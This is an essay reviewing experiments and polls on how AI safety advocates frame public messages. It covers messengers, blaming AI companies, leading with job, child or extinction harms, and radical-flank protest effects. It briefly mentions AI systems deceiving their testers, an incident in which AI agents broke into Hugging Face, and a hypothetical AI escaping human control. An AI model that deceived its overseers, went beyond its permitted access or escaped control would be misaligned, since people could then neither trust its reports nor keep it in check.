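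Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied the source of a message while keeping its content almost the same. They preregistered their hypotheses and received some of their funding from a Canadian research council. They recruited Americans through an online platform and kept 2,142 after excluding inattentive participants. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment that was either favourable or unfavourable to AI and credited its facts to either a scientist's work or a news article. A control group read nothing.

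The content mattered a lot. People who read that AI could use as much electricity as whole countries rated its environmental effect 29 points lower than the control group did, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies was 5 points higher, on a scale of the same length. The source made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge after reading a favourable text. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result.

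This experiment does not show that messengers are unimportant. The versions differed in only a few words, and neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious stake in AI companies. Holly Elmore's argument is about people whom the industry pays, and the experiment didn't test such a messenger. Each group also had only about 430 members, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. Still, Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which four kinds of messenger made no difference but the content did. Readers of a short text may pay little attention to where its facts come from.

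People may listen more closely to someone they recognise. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a study by the research group Diffusion, describes five British focus groups held in April 2026, in which nobody could name a person they trusted on AI. One participant complained that "there's no Brian Cox for AI", referring to the physicist who presents popular television programmes. Nearly every safety researcher is a stranger to an audience like this, and the researcher's employer may be one of the few things the audience learns about them.

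### Who gets the blame

Diffusion also argues that promising to rein in the power of technology billionaires was the only approach it tested that appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform UK supporters on the right. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Diffusion gave no weight to those who would not state their ethnicity or education, so the national results rest on 2,774 people. Philanthropic donors paid for the study and, according to Stone, had no influence on it.

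Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5% chose the first and 27.1% the second. Support for reining in billionaires was 90% among Green voters, 62% among Labour voters and 55% among Reform voters. Conservatives split almost evenly, with 47% for reining them in and 49% for supporting business.

This is a good sign for a populist coalition, but it comes from a poll question, not an experiment. Respondents weren't asked to choose between an argument that blames billionaires and a milder one for the same rules. Stone also writes that Reform and Green voters both want stronger rules on AI, so they agree on more than billionaires. Someone who resents billionaires may have no opinion on what an AI company should do before it releases a model.

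Diffusion tested two versions of the accusation against the same pro-business alternative. One accused billionaires and wealthy corporations of using AI to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages. The other accused them of using AI to "take over and control too many aspects of our lives". Stone concludes that the second did slightly better among the most populist groups, but the report's figures are more mixed.

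Diffusion had sorted the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. Among the Alarmed Populists, who are the most worried, 91% sided with the accusation about wealth and 85% with the one about control. Among the Market Optimists, who like business and technology, 42% sided with the accusation about control and 31% with the one about wealth. Advocates who want to persuade people friendly to business might therefore do better to talk about power than profits, though most Market Optimists rejected both accusations.

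#### Naming a culprit on the dial

The survey also included a dial test of five recorded messages, played in random order. Respondents moved a slider between 0 and 100, starting at 50, as they listened, and later gave each message a considered score. A message about paying artists and writers for the work that AI companies use scored highest, at 75.4. A call for an independent regulator scored 72.7, a message about protecting workers 72.2, and an optimistic one about innovation 67.1. The fifth message, about long-term risks, had the lowest slider reading at its end.

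Diffusion concludes that a message's success depends most on whether it names specific actors, identifies a concrete harm and offers a clear remedy. The copyright message fits this well. It named technology firms led by American billionaires. As people heard the line "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average slider reading rose 11.6 points in eight seconds.

But the five messages also differed in subject, wording and proposed law, so we can't isolate the effect of naming a culprit. People may care more about paying artists than about economic growth. In the second most successful message, Stone picks out the regulator, not a company, so naming someone who could fix the problem may help as much as naming someone who caused it.

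Dial ratings are hard to interpret, as the message about workers shows. When it accused "global corporations" of wanting to replace British workers and send the profits overseas, two of the six groups moved their sliders below 50. Stone thinks they were objecting to the prospect of losing their jobs rather than to the message. This is plausible, but it means that both a rise and a fall after an attack on companies count as a success. To test his interpretation, researchers would have to question some people who had heard the message with the attack and others who had heard it without.

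In the focus groups, critics of the same message objected mostly to its patriotic opening. One participant, an employment lawyer, suggested replacing it with a list of people who work in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms: "Keep the substance. Lose the flag." She objected to how the message portrayed the victims but was content to leave the corporations as the villain.

#### Asking twice, and asking at random

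In what it calls A/B tests, Diffusion asked respondents the same policy questions before and after telling them about the popularity of AI companies. Government oversight's lead over voluntary safety measures grew from 57 to 62 points. The lead for protecting creators against AI companies grew more, from 42 to 52 points.

Everyone saw the information, so there was no control group. Support for overseeing AI companies grew by 5 points, but so did opposition to a national digital identity scheme, which has little to do with AI companies. Some of the change may therefore have come from answering the questions a second time.

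Diffusion used random assignment for one comparison, according to the methods section of *UK Compass*, the online edition of its report. Respondents rated how important it was for the government to create strong AI laws. Some saw only that question, while others saw it with "rather than relying on technology from the United States" or "before China does" added at the end.

The American version raised the importance people gave to such laws by 10 points nationally, and the Chinese version raised it by 2. If Diffusion divided people evenly, each group had roughly 900, and the first difference is probably too large to be chance. The American version raised importance by 33 points among Alarmed Populists and lowered it by 7 among Market Optimists, though the results for these smaller groups are much less certain.

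Even in this comparison, the groups answered slightly different questions. People who saw the American version may have been endorsing British technology more than strict laws. A cleaner test would have shown people a statement about American companies first, then asked everyone about the laws in the same words.

#### Populist videos for Democrats

Blaming corporations can also increase support for a party. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck from Blue Rose Research, summarises experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos. In these experiments, populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

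The one script reproduced in the slides warns that "mega-corporations" will fire everyone and keep the profits, then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for these. The script ends by contrasting politicians who "work for the bots" with those who work for the viewer.

Support for Democrats is the wrong measure of success for a safety advocate. A video could win votes for the party without making anyone more interested in safety tests, and could also attach the issue to one party, which many advocates want to avoid. The script's promises may have persuaded viewers more than its attack on corporations did. Blue Rose also gives no sample sizes for the video experiments and names no client, so it is hard to judge how reliable the ranking of topics is.

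The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank friendly to the industry, calls the slides a Democratic Party messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda*. It objects that Blue Rose's polls force people into false choices. One question asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies "even if" they profit while eliminating American jobs. ITIF also says the script's claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years has no credible basis.

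The complaint about false choices is fair and weakens the poll results. It does not weaken the video experiments in the same way, because there Blue Rose was testing the loaded language itself. The complaint about the jobs figure matters more for anyone who wants to use the method. The script gives no source for the figure, and a political party may recover from such an exaggeration more easily than safety researchers, who ask people to believe them about dangers most people cannot check.

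#### The results FrameWorks did not publish

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. It assigned people at random either to read a short text for at least 30 seconds or, as a control group, to go straight to the questions. The methods supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports 7,867 participants in the experiments and 8,255 in all, including those in interviews, focus groups and a pilot survey.

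Two of the texts in the third experiment described a rigged system. One blamed the wealthy and powerful in general, and the other blamed big corporations for putting "profits over people". The researchers asked participants about their support for regulation and how much a candidate's position on AI mattered to their vote. This was close to an ideal test of what happens when advocates blame companies, but FrameWorks published no results for either text. Its appendix of figures includes only data that support its recommendations, so the two texts may have had no effect, or an unwelcome one.

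The closest published result comes from two texts that compared AI to an echo. The first said that AI echoes society's biases. Its readers' agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was only 1.75% higher than that of people who had read nothing. The second added that powerful people have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests, and its readers' agreement was 6.5% higher than the control group's. Mentioning power therefore seems to have made the harm more believable. However, the second text did not name companies, and people who believe in a harm may not want a law against it.

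FrameWorks Institute nevertheless advises advocates to mention the "handful of powerful companies" that control AI. This advice rests on August 2024 interviews with 50 people who discussed AI before and after reading one of several texts. After reading, they thought more readily of solutions such as industry regulation. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of this change came from the text and how much from talking about AI with an interviewer.

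FrameWorks tried such texts because it had found that when AI does harm, people tend to blame whoever used it, not the company that made it. This finding and polls in which most people distrust AI companies can both be true, since a person can distrust a company and still hold a fraudster responsible for misusing its product. Advocates who want people to blame the developer may therefore have to explain what it did wrong rather than rely only on its bad reputation.

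The FrameWorks approach has a drawback for advocates who worry about existential risk. The interview texts began by explaining that AI has no awareness or consciousness. In interviews and focus groups, this reassured some people who had feared that AI might take over, which FrameWorks counts as a success. An advocate who used the whole text might persuade people to hold companies responsible for biased software but also make them worry less about losing control of AI.

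### Company researchers and independent researchers

None of these tests compared the same warning from a safety researcher at an AI company and from an independent one. Engagious used chief executives, Brodeur and colleagues compared scientists with journalists, and the Institute for Family Studies removed the names. They therefore don't test Elmore's claim that working for a company makes a warning less convincing.

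There are good reasons to expect a warning about AI to be either more or less credible when it comes from an AI company's employee. People already discount reassurance from those with something to gain. In a survey of 2,716 people in March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 67% distrusted government and technology leaders who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. An employee who criticises their company's profitable product, by contrast, seems to be speaking against their own interest. But listeners might suspect that the employee is advertising how powerful the product is, or wonder why someone so worried still works there.

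How people respond to a messenger may depend on whom the messenger blames. An AI company employee who describes a danger but accuses nobody could sound like a company spokesperson. If the same employee accuses the company of recklessness, they take a personal risk, so people may believe them more. A university researcher who makes the same accusation risks less and might look like an activist. An experiment should therefore vary both who delivers the warning and whom they blame.

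One experiment could show people a short statement by a researcher who reports that AI systems have deceived the people testing them. Her name, experience and qualifications would stay the same, but she would work on safety at a leading AI company in one version, have just resigned from that job in another, and work at a university in a third. Half the readers of each version would see only the warning, and the other half would also read that she considers the companies reckless. A control group would read about something else.

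Afterwards, everyone would answer the same question about a law that requires independent safety tests and delays new products. The invented results below show what could happen.

| Researcher | Support after the warning alone | Support after the warning and the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Works at an AI company | 60% | 68% |
| Recently resigned from the company | 62% | 67% |
| Works at a university | 64% | 62% |

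If 58% of the control group supported the law, every version of the warning would have raised support. Averaged over the versions with and without the accusation, the company researcher (64%) and the university researcher (63%) would look about equally persuasive. But the accusation would have raised support by 8 points when it came from the company researcher and lowered it by 2 when it came from the university researcher. A study that varied only the messenger, or only the blame, could miss this 10-point difference and lead to poor advice for advocates.

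The number of people the experiment needs depends on the smallest difference worth finding. If two messengers produce support of p₁ and p₂, the number of people required for each messenger is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. If support is 60% in one group and 65% in the other, n is about 1,470 per group. Testing three messengers against a control group would require about 5,900 people, fewer than FrameWorks surveyed.

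Such a sample could also detect the difference of 10 points in the table, because about 735 people would read each version. Detecting a difference of 5 points in the effect of the accusation would require four times as many people. A team with less money could leave out the researcher who resigned and compare only a current employee with an outsider.

The experiments should measure more than support for the law. The researchers could ask whether people believed the warning, whether they thought the speaker was honest, and whether they saw safety work at AI companies as a real attempt to reduce the danger. They could also let people send a message to their representative, which would measure mobilisation better than asking whether they intend to act. Asking the main questions again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasted. The researchers should also register their plan in advance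 and publish every result, including those for versions that failed.

Nobody contradicts the speaker in a survey text. When a real employee accuses an AI company, journalists ask the company for a response, and its defenders may question the employee's motives. A second experiment could also show respondents a reply from the company, randomly assigned to be either a denial or a promise to do better, and test whether the warning still persuades them.

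## Experiments on which harms to put first

Advocates have to choose which of AI's dangers to talk about first, as well as who delivers the message and whom to blame. A campaign can hold companies to account for harm that has already happened, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, or it can warn that AI may one day kill everyone. Warnings of extinction came last in two message tests from 2025 and 2026. But other experiments found that such warnings make people worry more, so the ranking depends partly on what researchers measure.

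### A contest between 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

The researchers used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and marked the most and least compelling of the four. Each respondent therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average. This method forces people to choose between messages. On an ordinary rating scale, many would give nearly every message 8 or 9 out of 10, and the researchers would learn little about which was stronger.

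The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

If respondents see a message about jobs 1,000 times and choose it as best 400 times and as worst 150 times, it scores (400 − 150) / 1,000 = 0.25. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores always average zero. Unless they all tie, some messages must therefore score below zero even if all 18 are excellent, and 18 useless messages could get the same scores.

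Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons had modest success, while respondents more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it did worst across all demographics, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

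Each theme had three messages, so one bad message could lower the theme's average. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that its theme's average would have risen to zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the tactic, such as stating a risk plainly or telling a story, but three messages are too few to rule out that another message about extinction would do better.

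Respondents also had to guess what would move them to act, and the focus groups give a reason to doubt those guesses. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The top-scoring theme may therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

The test provides little evidence about holding companies to account, because its themes were kinds of harm. In a message about jobs, for example, advocates can blame an AI company, an employer or nobody. The inequality theme came closest to accusing the powerful, and it did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34.

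Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for messages about extinction to do worse than the others. But the result supports their paper's recommended strategy of starting with everyday harms.

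### Social Change Lab's British trial

Social Change Lab describes its randomised trial with 3,467 participants in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The Lab tested 11 arguments to find out which of AI's harms "actually move people from concern to action", and gave participants something to sign. Environmental harms were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, although people mention them most often unprompted, and extinction came last. The article also appeared in Truthout as *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*.

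*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, adds that the Lab preregistered the trial and ran it in March 2026 with British adults. It also gives some scores from the Lab's index of willingness to act:

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores are an index, not percentages of people. Researchers usually build such an index by setting the strongest argument at 100 and scaling the rest in proportion. If the environmental argument had made 7 more people in every 100 willing to act, and the extinction argument 1 more, the scores would be 100 and 14. The scores would be the same if the increases had been 0.7 and 0.1, which are too small for a campaign to notice.

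Even the seven-to-one ratio is meaningful only if zero on the index means no effect. If zero is the bottom of a scale of willingness, the extinction argument could have had almost any effect, including a negative one. Only a comparison with people who read no argument could show what effect it had.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. But that figure combines the readers of every argument, and some people will sign almost any reasonable petition they see. Comparing the arguments by signatures would also be difficult. If the Lab gave each participant one argument and divided people evenly, about 300 read each. With groups that size and about a quarter of people signing, researchers can reliably detect only differences of at least around 10 percentage points.

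Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This may encourage advocates who want to hold companies to account, since people are usually angry at someone, but it doesn't show that anger led people to act. The Lab randomly assigned the arguments, but it couldn't randomly assign emotions. Someone who already disliked technology companies might have become angry and signed the petition because of that dislike.

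The trial does not seem to have tested accountability directly. The Lab's article and the forum post name six of the 11 arguments, all about harms: the environment, jobs, relationships, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. A test of accountability would tell some people how much water a data centre uses, and tell others both the amount and which company had kept it secret.

Social Change Lab also has ties to advocacy. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors finance projects, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". The Lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder, James Özden, worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. The Lab later wrote that its results should interest climate organisers and their funders. Preregistration limits how much these sympathies can affect the analysis,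 but it doesn't guarantee that all 11 arguments were equally well written.

The forum post reports the same pattern outside the experiments. About 300 people joined the London march of February 2026, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, because marching takes much longer than signing a petition. The petitioners also had a local decision to influence, whereas town councils have no comparable vote on superintelligence. As Social Change Lab points out, a data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and officials can refuse.

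### Preference and persuasion

In experiments published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about the present harms, whichever headlines they read.

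This result fits the two message tests, because people tend to prefer messages they already agree with. A translator who has feared for her job since 2023 might choose a message about jobs as the most compelling, even though she learns nothing new from it. A warning about extinction might strike her as odd and still leave her more worried. The jobs message would score higher in MaxDiff, but the extinction warning could have the larger effect in an experiment that measured changes in concern.

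Hoes and Gilardi's finding also counts against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding doesn't show how such talk affects funding or regulators' attention. Advocates can at least mention both kinds of danger without expecting one to distract people from the other.

However, more concern does not necessarily lead to more action. In two large experiments, researchers used conversational AI to try to change people's attitudes and persuade them to sign real petitions or give to charity. The AI systems raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. An international experiment on climate change found a similar gap. Gloomy messages made people 12% more likely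 to share pro-environmental messages on social media, but none of the approaches tested increased support for a tree-planting scheme, and some reduced people's willingness to take part. Advocates therefore can't infer from Hoes and Gilardi's result whether a warning about extinction would bring in petition signatures, or from Social Change Lab's whether an argument about water would make anyone worry about losing control of AI.

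How advocates describe a harm can matter too. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the size of the problem. The researchers measured people's concern about AI before and after they read the story. Concern rose with every story, but more with the stories about one victim.

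Readers also rated those stories as more vivid, and the researchers attributed the extra concern to this. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because a story that worries someone for another reason may also seem more vivid to them.

The most compelling story described a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was set in the future, while the other stories came from news reports. People can evidently worry about something that has not happened yet if they can picture it happening to someone. Unlike a short story, a slogan usually has no room for a character, which may be why the one-line story about an AI therapist failed in the MaxDiff test.

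### Why extinction warnings may fall flat

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction warnings. They borrow all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

The first explanation is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own death defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore attract attention and then make readers look for reasons to reject it. But fear of death can't be the whole explanation, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality. News of suicides linked to chatbots also drew intense public interest.

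Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast things grow when they keep doubling. Something that doubles every month becomes 4,096 times as large in a year, far more than most people would guess. Scenarios in which AI quickly improves itself depend on such growth, so the bias could explain why people who expect steady progress reject them as absurd. However, advocates can also warn of extinction without giving a timetable.

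Concern for others seems to explain the response to messages about jobs and children better than concern for oneself. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect), and most people have had a job or know a child, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though many of them must have retired, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. Concern for others was also one of the three things that moved people to act in Social Change Lab's trial, along with anger and the sense that a harm is happening now.

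The forum post suggests that extinction makes a poor story because it leaves no survivors for the audience to root for. Social Change Lab made a related argument in Waging Nonviolence (2025), before its trial. It noted that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had said he was worried about the end of humanity, but the news soon moved on. The Lab wanted credible people who could describe the threats "in human terms".

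People may also choose other messages simply because they think extinction is unlikely, as most people did in polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. If so, no special psychological theory is needed to explain their choice.

If disbelief is the main obstacle, events could remove it. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion even though it depicted mass death. They argue that viewers could imagine the disaster because they knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, an AI system that escapes human control and does visible damage could make warnings of extinction easier to believe.

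All four experiments on AI harms took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and before Jacob Coxon's warning that September. The stories about victims are the oldest; the researchers drafted them with a chatbot in June 2023. After the Hugging Face incident, about 100 people a week signed up to volunteer for PauseAI, and this rose to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. A few hundred volunteers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but extinction might no longer come last if someone repeated the experiments.

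Catastrophe might not be the best harm to put first. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) still recommended starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising catastrophe. Engagious did not test this order against others in a randomized experiment. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that public opinion is shifting rapidly but that AI is not yet extremely important to most people.

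### What campaigns on present harms can win

Advocates who mainly fear extinction gain from a campaign about present harms only if the resulting laws also reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory tests before release, independent audits, liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They cite Google searches for "AI regulation" as evidence that news of such deaths can attract interest in regulation. These searches stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the first AI safety summit, then rose when the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine became news in August 2025. Searches are a crude measure of interest, though, and the rise may have been brief.

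Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent because holding a company to account for one death helped to produce rules that reached well beyond it. The forum post traces much of the support for the Act to the death of Molly Russell, whose father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had promoted. A coroner attributed her death partly to "the negative effects of online content", and attention turned from bad posts to the company's design choices. The Act gave platforms broad duties, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots.

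But a company or government can respond to a narrow complaint by fixing only that problem. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended chats after facing lawsuits linked to the deaths of teenagers. The ban may protect teenagers, but it doesn't make any AI system easier to control. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns could get no further than parental controls and warnings, and say that advocates would have to keep connecting each harm to the need for broader rules.

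Environmental campaigns may be the furthest from producing AI safety rules, despite their high score in the British trial. Residents of the Dutch town of Zeewolde and Extinction Rebellion campaigners fought a data centre that Meta planned there, and Meta abandoned it in July 2022. The campaign also led the Netherlands to restrict data centres larger than 70 megawatts to two sites, but this limits where companies build, not which models they train. The warnings about electricity use that Brodeur and colleagues tested likewise raised support for environmental rules, which are not the same as safety tests.

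A future trial could offer every participant two petitions, one for limits on data centres and one for independent tests of new AI models. If people who had read about data centres' water and electricity use signed only the first, the environmental argument would mobilise people but do little to win the laws that safety advocates want.

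## What confrontational campaigns do to public support

AI protests are still small and recent, so advocates' evidence on how blockades, hunger strikes or open attacks on an industry affect the public comes mostly from other movements, especially climate activism. Much of it concerns the radical flank effect, which Holly Elmore relied on when she predicted that outside pressure would make moderate insiders look more reasonable.

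The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights organisations in the 1960s. As more radical black organisations grew, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. But history alone can't show which change caused the other. A group may turn radical because a moderate rival is already getting most of the attention.

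### Radical tactics and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that were run to separate cause from effect. They had 2,772 participants, and one was about animal rights and the other about the climate. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers randomly varied the first group's demands and tactics, while the second was always the same moderate group.

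In the climate experiment, the first group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Participants then rated their support for the moderate group, with these average scores out of 100:

| First group's demand | First group peaceful | First group destructive |
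|---|---|---|
| End fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Destructive tactics by one group, such as throwing stones, raised support for a more moderate group by nearly 4 points on average. They also made people about 4 points more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. The demands of the group using these tactics made no significant difference. The moderate group looked less extreme by comparison, and people identified with it more.

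In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support when it used radical tactics as the moderate group gained. It lost even more when it made radical demands, which had no clear effect on support for the moderate group.

PauseAI is radical mainly in its demand, which is to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It forbids its members to break the law. In the table, it would belong in the cell with the one-year demand and peaceful tactics, where the moderate group's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Lawful marches for a pause may therefore not produce the benefit Elmore expects, at least among the public. The experiments did not study legislators, who might pay more attention to demands when they have to choose between a ban and a modest bill.

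Simpson and colleagues point out that their design makes participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. In real life, opponents of a movement also try to persuade people that its moderates and radicals are the same.

### A week of motorway protests

In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which knew the dates in advance, surveyed 1,741 people through YouGov just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the study in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Simpson also led the earlier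 experiments, so this study is not entirely independent of them.

The rise alone is weak evidence, because the United Nations climate summit COP27 was taking place at the same time. The researchers checked whether support for Friends of the Earth had risen more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It had, but the link was weak. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that greater awareness would explain only about a third of the rise in support, even if the link was entirely causal.

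Following the climate news closely that fortnight might have made people both more aware of Just Stop Oil and more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that these people should then also have become more supportive of climate policies, which they did not. That reply is reasonable, but the first survey may have sharpened the contrast between the two organisations by asking about them together.

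Support for climate policies rose during the fortnight, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything, their support rose slightly less, though that difference could be chance. One organisation's blockade can therefore win supporters for another without increasing support for the policies that the second organisation wants. There were also weak signs of polarisation. Greater awareness tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who did not.

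AI safety groups may gain even less, because people who have never heard of the moderate groups can't find them reasonable by comparison. Before the M25 campaign, 87% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was well known too. By contrast, Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship for video creators, told Transformer that people outside Silicon Valley and Washington mostly respond to the AI safety community with "Who are you guys?"

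Disruption may do more to make an issue prominent than to win public support. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer about Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactics, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. But Rogers credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which she says helped moderate groups win policy changes. Home insulation was a cheap and uncontroversial demand that few people had thought about, so the government could grant it without siding with the protesters. A government would find it much harder to grant a pause in AI development quietly.

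### When protesters turn violent

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm et al., 2024) tested whether violence by one group helps its peaceful allies. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a larger and a smaller protest group. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third only the smaller group was violent. The researchers then compared reactions to groups that were described in the same words but had different allies.

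Two experiments on violent protest gave different results. Among 485 people who read about a British campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, the peaceful group gained support from having a violent ally. Among 455 people who read about an American campaign against fracking, the contrast mainly hurt the violent group, which got less support beside a peaceful ally than beside another violent one. In the American experiment, the protesters' tactics also mattered more to people who sympathised with the cause. Violence by some members of a movement may therefore have the most effect on the people most likely to join it.

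Evidence from real events is also inconclusive. Dasch and colleagues cite research in which a Green Party received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and a riot reduced support for anti-austerity protests in Barcelona. But other researchers predicted that conservatives would support Black Lives Matter's policy goals more if a mix of peaceful and violent protests occurred near them in 2020.

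The results are clearer for the group that uses extreme tactics. In six experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford's business school. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Blockades and spray paint alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. The two findings are compatible, since people can stop identifying with a cause and still agree with its aims.

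Violence can also increase support for the people it targets. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, 800 people read a scenario based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racist protesters used violence, people supported them less and the white nationalists more. Violence by the white nationalists did not have the same effect, probably because people already viewed them so negatively. If this also holds for AI, an attack on an AI executive could increase sympathy for AI companies, even though most people distrust them.

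### Accusing an industry

A campaign can confront an industry with words alone. Gambling companies tell their customers to "gamble responsibly", which makes the harm sound like the gambler's fault. Australia and Britain are replacing such slogans with independently written messages, as governments did on tobacco packaging. Some campaigners want these messages to accuse the companies.

*‘Gambling products are designed to be addictive’* (Spicer, Peixoto De Andrade and colleagues, 2026) tested ten accusations of this kind on 4,094 British gamblers. Participants believed them and thought they were relevant to people harmed by gambling. The statement in the title drew the most positive written comments. The messages appeared in random order, and participants rated later ones more highly, so an accusation may become more convincing as people hear it in different forms.

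This is useful evidence for AI campaigners because the participants were the industry's own customers, who might be expected to defend it. But they were rating messages, and a gambler can agree that a slot machine is addictive without wanting a new law. Many participants also still saw gambling as a matter of personal responsibility. The FrameWorks Institute found a similar pattern with AI, where people tend to blame harm on whoever used the system.

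Gamblers can also check the accusation against their own experience. A teenager who stays up talking to a companion chatbot, or the teenager's parent, could similarly check a claim that its makers designed it to be hard to leave. But an office worker who uses AI to summarise emails has no experience that would support a claim that its developer is risking human extinction. The gambling study is therefore better evidence for campaigning with accusations about present products than with accusations about future ones.

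### Promises and public rules

Campaigns against companies often end in a voluntary promise, which can make a law harder to win. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

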